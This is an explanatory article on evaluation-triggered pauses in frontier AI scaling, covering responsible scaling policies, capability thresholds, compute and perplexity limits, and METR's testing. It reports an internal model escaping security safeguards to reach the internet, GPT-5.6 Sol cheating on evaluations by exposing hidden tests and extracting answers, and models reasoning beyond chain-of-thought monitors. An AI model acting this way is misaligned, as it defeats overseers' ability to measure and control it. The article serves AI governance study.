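# Evaluation thresholds as triggers for pausing AI scaling

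## What an evaluation-triggered pause is

An evaluation-triggered pause is a rule that AI developers adopt in advance for when to stop making their systems more powerful. If tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, its developer, and perhaps every developer, halts certain work until there is evidence that continuing is safe enough. Researchers developed the idea in 2023, and many large AI companies have since published safety policies with some version of it.

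The rule concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make these models more capable by scaling, which means using more computation, data or training, including training after the first large run. Scaling can produce abilities that nobody planned, and some could do severe harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for such an ability, for example whether a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the rule requires action, and the trigger is the observation that sets off the action. Designers often put the trigger somewhat below the level they believe is dangerous, because tests contain errors and models improve between tests.

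Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do, and guarding its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and retrain it until it stops refusing. A pause is a halt in work that, unlike a ban, ends when stated conditions are met.

Many halts in AI development are not evaluation-triggered pauses. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) reports three recent moves. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models because of an accident, in which an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. On 30 November Anthropic imposed a calendar-based delay of at least six weeks on the first large training run of its next model, and its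 chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no incident had prompted the decision. The same day OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers have safeguards in place before their systems cross successive thresholds of intelligence. Of the three moves, only this one has the conditional form of an evaluation-triggered pause, and it is still a proposal.

### One model through the loop

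In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett, who both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describe the rule as a loop of five steps. They wanted to know what should happen after a test finds something alarming, a question that most earlier work on testing had not addressed. To illustrate the steps, suppose that company A is partway through training a model, M, while companies B and C train models of about the same size.

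First, A's own staff or an outside auditor tests whether M could help someone make biological weapons. Alaga and Schuett did not say how much ability is too much. A year later, Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gave the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person he had in mind has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Testers can't run that experiment because it would mean making the weapon, so they use easier substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless organism or written questions about biology. A model that does badly on these substitutes probably can't manage the real task, but M does well on them.

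Under the scheme, a model fails by showing the dangerous ability, so M has failed and A pauses. It stops training M, including any fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), and postpones training runs on similar models. It does not release M. It restricts access to similar models that customers already use. This is possible only if A never published their weights, so Alaga and Schuett wanted participating companies to keep frontier weights private. A also holds back related research papers so that nobody else can quickly build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether A's researchers should stop the research itself.

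The third step separates this scheme from a company's private safety policy. B and C learn of the failure from A, a public announcement, or an auditor that works for all three. They then pause work on similar models, even though they have broken no rule and their own models may have passed every test, because they think what appeared in M will probably appear in models built like it.

During the pause, A contains M, for instance by disconnecting the machines that run it from outside networks, and tightens security against theft. Its researchers try to find out why M failed, retrain it to be safer, and prepare controls for an eventual release, such as limits on who may use it and for what. B and C take matching measures where they need them.

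Work resumes when M meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggested setting this threshold higher than the one that started the pause, with harder and more varied tests. Apart from caution, the reason is that A has just spent weeks or months adjusting M in response to one set of tests, so a pass on the same set might show only that M has learned those tests. A alone, the companies together, or an auditor or regulator could decide when work resumes. The choice of who decides matters because B and C will probably want to restart before A does. The rule applies every time a model fails, so everyone may have to pause again if M's successor fails.

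Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, ranging from one that relies only on public pressure to one required by law. In all four versions, they left the hardest terms undefined. They considered it beyond the scope of their paper to say which results are dangerous enough or which models count as "similar", though they mentioned architecture, size, training data and computation as possible measures of similarity. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that companies should pause development on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but this is weaker evidence than it appears because respondents could agree with that statement and still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough. They also acknowledged that the expected benefits rested on plausibility, since nobody had tried the scheme.

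### From one outline to many company policies

A few days before that paper appeared, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, published a narrower outline of what a single company could promise on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a document in which a developer states how much capability it can handle with its present safeguards, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR counted better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as scaling, so a company could not avoid the policy by improving a model without making it larger.

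METR listed five components. Limits are the observations that would show further scaling is unsafe. Protections are the safeguards that judgement depends on. Evaluation means procedures for catching early warning signs promptly. Response is the readiness to pause if a model exceeds the limits and the company cannot quickly improve its protections. Accountability covers how outsiders can check that the company does all this, and how the company avoids changing the policy hastily or secretly.

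METR illustrates how the components work together with the example of a model that could help with biological weapons. Its developer would need to ensure that users cannot get that help and that thieves cannot steal the weights. If it could not restrict use adequately, it would keep the model from everyone, including its own staff. If it could not secure the weights, it would protect them as well as it could and build no more such models until its security improved. METR thought a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause if a model had abilities that no known measures could protect against, such as the potential to cause human extinction.

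Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea, and his 2024 paper explained its general form, the if-then commitment. He credited the term to an earlier paper by others. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or development if necessary to meet that requirement. A company could adopt the commitment voluntarily, or a regulator could impose it. Karnofsky expected voluntary versions to serve as prototypes, with formal standards and then regulation following once people had learned which tests and safeguards work in practice.

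The voluntary versions spread fast. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had fairly detailed policies by September 2024, and 16 developers had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to write one. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such documents, by then known as frontier safety frameworks, during 2025. Karnofsky had judged in 2024 that even the best models were probably nowhere near his biological threshold, but during 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a crossing. They responded with stronger safeguards, which is one of the outcomes an if-then commitment allows. Most of the responses Bengio and colleagues list from these frameworks are safeguards or a withheld release, and only a few companies include a halt to development,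 for their most extreme cases.

### Why conditional

In 2023 the obvious alternative was an immediate pause. An open letter that spring had asked for a six-month halt to the largest training runs, regardless of test results. The people behind scaling policies thought a conditional pause could win support that an immediate one could not, mainly because people could accept it without changing their minds about the danger. Someone who expects dangerous abilities soon should expect the rule to trigger a pause soon, while someone who thinks they are decades away or will never come should expect it to require little more than running the tests.

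A promise to pause is also easier to get before it requires anyone to stop. Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) pointed out that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already hold. Before any model crosses the threshold, no company knows whether it will be the first to stop. Afterwards, one company has a valuable product to lose, and its rivals have an interest in how strictly everybody interprets the rule. An early agreement avoids some of that bargaining. With an early agreement, companies also know what to prepare. A company that expects a model with the dangerous ability in two years has that long to get its security and restrictions on use ready.

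The bargain is riskier for people worried about AI than for sceptics, however. A sceptic who signs up and turns out to be right loses almost nothing, while a worried person has accepted continued scaling on the strength of the tests and loses a great deal if they miss something. Karnofsky conceded that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely, and that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risk is huge and close. In October 2023, METR edited its outline after readers worried that people would see conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable global pause, if one were achievable. The edited text describes scaling policies as a first step that companies can take themselves, not as a replacement for regulation.

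### The dispute over whether it is a pause at all

A different objection came up within weeks of the first policies, that a company can comply with its policy without ever pausing. The security requirements, for example, are a list of measures that the company can carry out whenever it chooses. The measures may be expensive, but it is hard to picture a company that wants to keep scaling and has the money but cannot complete its own list. On this view, the policy is a schedule of work, and its commitment to pause has no practical effect.

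Hubinger, who disclosed that he was a researcher at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, took the opposite side. He argued that anyone who asks for a pause must have some idea of what would end it, so they should write that condition into a scaling policy and campaign for the policy. If they have no such condition in mind, in his view, they want a permanent stop, which he thought unrealistic for now. He added that even a permanent stop could be written as a policy whose thresholds are practically impossible to meet.

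Hubinger's better argument is about what the conditions would be. He held that testers can find out fairly reliably what a model can do if they fine-tune it and work carefully, but nobody knew how to test reliably what a model would try to do. For models that might be capable of taking control from people, he therefore wanted policies to leave the safety requirement openly blank until researchers understood a model's inner workings well enough to fill it in. Until then, companies that reached this level could not scale further, regardless of their budgets or the checklists they completed.

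Readers who replied to his post doubted that real policies looked like this. One wanted named tests, with one score that stops scaling and another that restarts it, and found mostly a promise in the existing documents to work things out later. Another complained that Anthropic's policy never mentioned that a pause might have to last years, and that METR's practical approach amounted to "never realistically pausing". This was slightly unfair to METR, whose text (at least as edited that October) does mention an indefinite pause, though only as something a policy might include.

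The critics and Hubinger disagreed less than it seemed, because each was right about a different kind of condition for resuming. The critics are right that the rule sets a timetable when the company can meet the condition itself. But if resuming depends on an unsolved problem, the rule can stop the company until that problem is solved, as Hubinger argued. Most of the conditions that companies had written down by late 2023 were ones they could meet by spending money.

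A company's record doesn't easily settle the matter either. Looking back in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky described one of the original goals as a forcing function: a company that has called a model unsafe without certain safeguards will work hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. If that works, the company never pauses. But it also won't pause if it sets its thresholds too high or reads its test results generously, and from outside these cases look much the same.

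Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), one reason was that crossing a threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The old policy evidently had some force, since the company had a reason to avoid triggering it. But it let Anthropic decide whether a pause was due even though Anthropic would bear the losses, and better tests would not remove that conflict of interest.

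### What such a rule has to specify

A workable rule has to specify six things. METR's five components cover most of them for a single company, but they leave out who else must stop. Alaga and Schuett address that question.

1. Quantity: which ability the rule is about, and how much of it is too much. "Help with biological weapons" is a topic. A 10 percent chance of success for a person with stated skills, money and time is a threshold, though a hard one to measure.
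2. Test: what testers do to find out, how often, how hard they try to bring out the model's full ability, and which result counts as the trigger.
3. Halt: which activities stop. Release, further training, use inside the company and research on similar models are separate choices, and a company can stop one while the others continue.
4. Release: what evidence ends the halt, and who judges it. This is the point on which the 2023 dispute turned.
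5. Parties: whether the rule binds the developer of the failing model, every developer with a similar model, or whole countries.
6. Enforcement: how outsiders would learn that a company had skipped a test or carried on through a halt, and what it would then cost the company.

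## What to measure and where to set the threshold

A pause is meant to prevent harm, so its trigger has to be something people can observe or estimate before the harm happens. There are four main candidates. Estimated risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Demonstrated capability is what a model manages to do in tests. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it became a serious candidate in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a measure for the whole industry.

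Quantities that developers know early tend to be poor guides to harm. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, but it can infer little from that number about the harm the model could do. An estimate of risk is directly about harm, but it requires a model to test and much guesswork after the tests.

| Quantity | What it tracks | When a developer knows it | How a company could game it | Whether it compares across companies |
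|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | Probability and size of a harm, given the safeguards | After testing, and only as an estimate | Choose favourable assumptions | Only if companies share a method |
| Demonstrated capability | Success on chosen tasks | Once there is a model to test, and again after each upgrade | Test half-heartedly, or pick easy-to-pass definitions | Yes, if everyone runs the same tests on the same budget |
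| Training compute | Effort spent on training | Before training starts | Train more efficiently, or relabel the work | Yes, since the unit is the same everywhere |
| Perplexity | Skill at predicting text | During the first large training run | Change the test text or how the model splits it, or shift effort to later training | Not without shared test text |

### Deriving a threshold from risk

Risk is the only one of the four quantities that also indicates where the threshold should be. Suppose a company has to choose between carrying on and pausing for three months. Call the cost of the pause C and the size of the harm L (for loss), and let p be the probability that carrying on for those three months causes the harm. Carrying on has an expected loss of p × L, while pausing costs C for certain. Stopping is the better choice when p × L is larger than C, which is the same as

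p > C/L

Meteorologists use this rule, which they call the cost-loss model, to decide when a forecast justifies taking precautions.

The numbers in this example are invented. If the pause costs $2 billion and the harm would cost $1 trillion, C/L is 0.002, so the company should pause once the probability of harm exceeds 0.2 percent. At a probability of 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $1 billion, which is less than the cost of pausing. At 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the company should pause. This assumes that the pause removes the danger completely. If it removes only half, because a rival carries on or thieves already have the weights, the threshold doubles to 0.4 percent.

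People disagree about every input to the formula. No catastrophe of the relevant kind has happened, so p can't be calculated from past frequencies. Analysts have to estimate it by judging who would attempt an attack, whether they would get hold of the model, and how much it would help them. L depends on what counts as a loss. Someone who includes the possibility of human extinction, and with it everyone who might have lived later, may put L a thousand times higher than someone thinking of a very bad cyberattack. The threshold then falls from 0.2 percent to 0.0002 percent, which is far below anything a test could detect, so the rule amounts to an immediate pause. C could include only the company's lost sales, or also the medicines delayed by the pause.

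The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose it would bear only $100 billion of the trillion-dollar harm, in lawsuits and lost business, but would pay the whole $2 billion for the pause. If it counted only its own losses, it would not pause until the chance of harm reached 2 percent, ten times the threshold it would use if it counted everyone's losses.

Risk estimates are so uncertain that few people propose halting work whenever one crosses a line. The formula is more useful for deciding how much capability is too much. Karnofsky's biological threshold, for example, is a model that gives a person without deep expertise a 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Let s be that chance, and let n be the expected number of people who would make a serious attempt during the period and get past the developer's safeguards. If such people have practically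 no chance without the model, the probability of catastrophe is roughly n × s. With the invented limit of 0.2 percent, a threshold of 10 percent is low enough only if n is 0.02 or less, which is about a one-in-fifty chance that any such person gets through. If n is 0.2, the threshold must fall to 1 percent.

This calculation also shows why capability thresholds usually come with safeguards. A developer that blocks nine out of ten attempts reduces n to a tenth of its value, and can accept a model ten times as helpful at the same risk. Some thresholds don't allow this trade. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a "red line" as a level of capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, while a "capability threshold" depends on both the capability and the safeguards. It notes that neither definition is universally accepted, so two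 companies that both promise a capability threshold may have promised different things.

### Writing a capability threshold that someone can test

A threshold is of little use as a trigger if people can argue about it after seeing the result. The invented example below shows four drafts of a threshold based on a worry about cyberattacks.

1. The model is dangerously good at hacking.
2. The model can break into a well-defended company's network without human help.
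3. The model takes full control of a simulated company network, which runs current commercial defences and which it has not met in training, in at least 3 of 10 attempts.
4. As in draft 3, with the model's refusals switched off, the tools that a criminal group could buy, seven days and $10,000 of computation for each attempt, and no human help after the start. If the model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the company stops training it.

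The first draft only names a topic. The second describes an ability, but after an alarming result a company could still say that the network was badly defended, or that one success in a hundred attempts does not count. The third specifies the target and the success rate. The fourth also specifies how hard the testers try and states the consequence.

The testing budget can determine the result. METR (2026) describes the usual practice for measuring model ability as fixing a budget and reporting each model's score at that budget. This works well if scores level off at a low budget, but less well if they keep rising at high budgets, because the reported score then depends on where the testers stopped. A company could honestly run the fourth draft's test at $100 per attempt and conclude that a model is safe, even though the model would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal with $10,000 to spend.

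Even with the fourth draft, somebody has to decide that 3 successes in 10 on a simulated network correspond to an unacceptable probability of damage in real ones, which brings back the dispute over p. The company might lower the trigger to 1 success in 10 as a safety margin.

Specific tests like this one measure a recognisable danger, but they cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. A general index partly avoids this problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale and covers models from different companies. But its margins of error are wide compared with the gaps between leading models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, with an interval of 149.0 to 157.0. If the companies had agreed to stop at 153,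 only Google would have had to stop, because of a difference that could easily be noise. A general score also doesn't show whether a model is strong in biology, hacking or something harmless.

Another difficulty is that testers can measure what a model does only once it exists, and by then somebody could steal its weights. Quantities that a developer can know sooner are attractive mainly for this reason.

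### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of the four quantities to observe. A developer has to plan for it before a large run, and an operation is the same unit in every company's data centre. That is why compute limits also appear in draft treaties. Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation with 45 participants alongside their survey. The most common argument for compute thresholds, made by 19 participants, was that they allow scrutiny before development and deployment. Twelve liked that compute is a number.

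More of them, 25, objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Fourteen added that a fixed number goes out of date quickly as developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Figures that Anthropic released two years later support these objections. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December of that year. A pause rule triggered at 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of the year's releases from one of the leading companies.

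A lower compute threshold would catch more models, but it would also catch harmless ones, and it would have to keep falling as training became more efficient. Developers look for ways to train with less compute as an ordinary part of their business, even when they aren't trying to evade a threshold, and a limit on compute makes those methods more valuable.

Another option is to limit the total compute a company uses to improve its models, rather than the compute in each training run. This requires deciding which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expected companies to adjust or reframe their work to fall outside the definition, so they preferred to count too much rather than too little. They observed that counting everything a company does would be the simplest and safest definition, but would also cut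 the compute available for safety research. They therefore proposed exempting some safety and product work, while conceding that narrower exemptions would be easier to judge. A limit on total compute can slow progress, but it doesn't test whether a model is dangerous, so it can serve as an evaluation-based trigger only when combined with one of the other quantities.

### What experts agreed on in 2024

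Schuett and colleagues ran the public consultation from late July to the start of October 2024 and surveyed experts between mid-September and mid-October, when governments and companies were starting to write thresholds into rules. They invited 379 people to the survey, mostly from an expert network connected with the OECD, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 optional statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and each statement received between 112 and 161 responses.

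| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
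| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants agreed most on what makes a good threshold in general and least on what to do with particular thresholds. They were most divided on the statement that some thresholds should use training compute, followed by the statement that capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development. About 22 percent were neutral on the second statement, and almost a third were neutral on whether thresholds need to be numbers or numerical ranges.

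Private-sector respondents differed from the others on several questions. They leaned slightly against using compute to identify systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it (0.79). They were also less inclined to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08 against 0.70). The survey doesn't show whether they differed because they knew more about the practical problems or because they had an interest in looser rules.

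The results are weaker evidence for thresholds than the high scores might suggest. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledged that their questions may have implied that they are. The highest-scoring qualities also conflict with each other. Compute is the easiest item on the list for outsiders to verify but the least future-proof.

### Perplexity

Pachocki's proposal is partly an attempt to get around this conflict, with a number that a developer can calculate early but that reflects how good the model is, whatever it cost to train. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. To measure perplexity, testers give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned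 to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the formula in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* is

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the inverses multiply to 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. It is about 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one, and it would be zero for a model that predicted every token with certainty.

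Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although he acknowledged that they help competitors see where the company stands. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the main ones. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was at about 0.99. GPT-4 was at about 0.91 and could productively use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer mathematical questions that had been open for years. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 across these models.

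The case for a limit rests on Pachocki's argument that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. A measure of prediction can therefore show that new abilities are likely, even when nobody has a test for them. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, does not know what they will be, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also warned that AI could help produce a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Perplexity would reflect such advances whether people or machines made them, and whether or not they needed more compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who preferred perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

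He proposed that developers agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. On 30 November OpenAI made this part of its broader proposal for shared capability thresholds. It described perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations. It wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

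This is a different kind of threshold from one derived from p > C/L. Setting a limit at 0.70 with that formula would require knowing the probability of harm at 0.70, and by Pachocki's own account nobody knows which abilities will appear there. That ignorance is his reason for stopping. It is a defensible reason, but it would apply almost equally well at 0.72 or 0.68, so the exact number would have to be negotiated.

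### Problems with a limit on perplexity

Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki conceded. The scores are hard to compare across companies, do not correspond directly to any task that people care about, miss improvements made outside pretraining, and have an unknown floor. The floor exists because some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. Near it, a tiny improvement in the score could accompany a large increase in ability, so evenly spaced limits would not mark equal increases in danger.

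Perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies partly because companies split text differently. In the example above, the weaker model gave the whole text a probability of 1/64 and had a perplexity of 4. If another company's model gave the same text the same probability but split it into six tokens, the formula would use the sixth root of 64, and its perplexity would be 2, half as high, even though it predicts the text no better. Companies could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. OpenAI's own series may have a similar problem. Mowshowitz notes that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it splits text, and that the published curve may not correct for the change.

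The choice of test text is harder to fix. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training. Another company could run that test only if OpenAI shared the code, and it could then train on that code or something similar. An outside body could keep a secret set of texts and run every company's models on it, but the score of a model trained mostly on code would still depend on how much code the set contained. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers the companies' scores not directly comparable. Mowshowitz thinks this matters less at first, because the trend within one company's models is already informative.

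Perplexity's most damaging weakness is that it can miss changes in capability after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and actions and has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. This training can change what a model can do without changing its pretraining loss. In reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the corresponding curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

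| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on capability. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

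In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a post of 30 November 2026, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He looked at reasoning models whose weights are public. Among those with the same perplexity, the capability score rose 52 percent as fast over time as it did at the frontier of public-weight reasoning models, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading private models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that the result applies to private models, particularly once a limit is in force. His doubt is reasonable, because a company that can't improve its pretraining will move money and researchers into whatever the limit leaves open.

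IT之家 reports that Kaplan thought this shift could itself be dangerous. Reinforcement learning with badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with larger pretraining runs also behaved somewhat better. An automated measure of misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, through 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 and 2.79 for Opus 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit that encouraged smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning might therefore produce worse behaviour at the same level of ability. The evidence for this is weak, as Kaplan partly acknowledged, because the models have also become more aware of being tested and may behave better for that reason.

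Perplexity looks like a fairly good measure of one danger, which is that monitors will learn less from a model's written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan, too, accepted that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally. This supports OpenAI's choice of monitorability as the condition for passing the first threshold, and it suggests a narrower use for perplexity. A low score could show when the existing monitors need checking or replacing, while other tests determine whether the model is dangerous in biology or cybersecurity.

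The two companies disagree less than their exchange might suggest, since OpenAI never proposed perplexity as the only measure. Kaplan's alternative is to measure capabilities after all training, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside assessors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Using several measures would make it harder for a company to keep improving its models unnoticed. But the companies would also need to agree on what to do when the measures conflict, as the measures would have for GPT-4.5 and o3. There will be more false alarms if any one measure can stop work, while requiring all of them would delay a pause until the slowest measure reaches its threshold.

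Neither proposal sets a numerical threshold yet. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki gave no first limit and no date, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he did not specify what the safety milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. His proposal is still at about the stage of the second of the four drafts above.

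## How tests show that a threshold has been crossed

Testers have to infer a dangerous ability from easier tasks, and each step of that inference can go wrong. One step failed in METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and METR published how it still reached a conclusion.

### From a threat to a finding

OpenAI's safety policy has a threshold, called Critical, for the threat of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. In June, METR (2026) assessed whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached that threshold and whether it could automate AI research completely.

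According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding problems as proxy tasks (easier substitutes for the real task), which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. A model that can't finish a day's programming on its own is unlikely to replace a research team, but one that programs well could still choose poor experiments.

The score is expressed as the time people take to complete the same tasks. METR records how long someone with the right expertise takes on each task, and it found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that these times strongly predict whether a model will succeed. Testers fit a curve of the model's success rate against these times and find the task length at which it would succeed half the time, which METR calls the 50 percent time horizon. If a model completes 90 percent of tasks that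 take people one hour, 50 percent of those that take eight hours and 20 percent of those that take thirty hours, its horizon is eight hours, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They switch off its refusals, because someone who stole the weights would do the same. They run it in a harness, a program that lets the model issue commands and receive the results. They try different prompts, allow plenty of computation and may fine-tune the model on similar tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version called "railfree", presumably without the usual restrictions. It also provided access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Even careful elicitation gives only a lower limit on ability, since someone may later find a better prompt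 or harness.

The test failed at the scoring step. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in its standard harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the secret tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results under other ways of counting them.

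| How METR counted cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the resulting figures a robust measurement.

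METR still had to give an answer, so it relied on judgement. Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. METR therefore believed that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the Critical threshold. That was probably right, but the trend is least reliable as evidence about a model that jumps far ahead of it, and that is the dangerous case in which a pause rule is most needed. The judgement also relied on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company under assessment.

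### When the tasks run out

Testers need both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to estimate its horizon. By early 2026, METR was short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, a model only two months older, but the interval was too wide to tell whether this apparent sharp acceleration was real. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

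Human completion times are also less reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the other 26. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample, drawn from its own circle. Errors in the human times cause errors in a model's measured time horizon. If experts would need 20 hours for a task that METR lists at 10, a model that completes it gets too low a score.

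*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports two of the results. METR's staff scored new tests of AI that models had designed and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to research than coding problems are, but a computer can't score them, so testing is slower and scorers can disagree.

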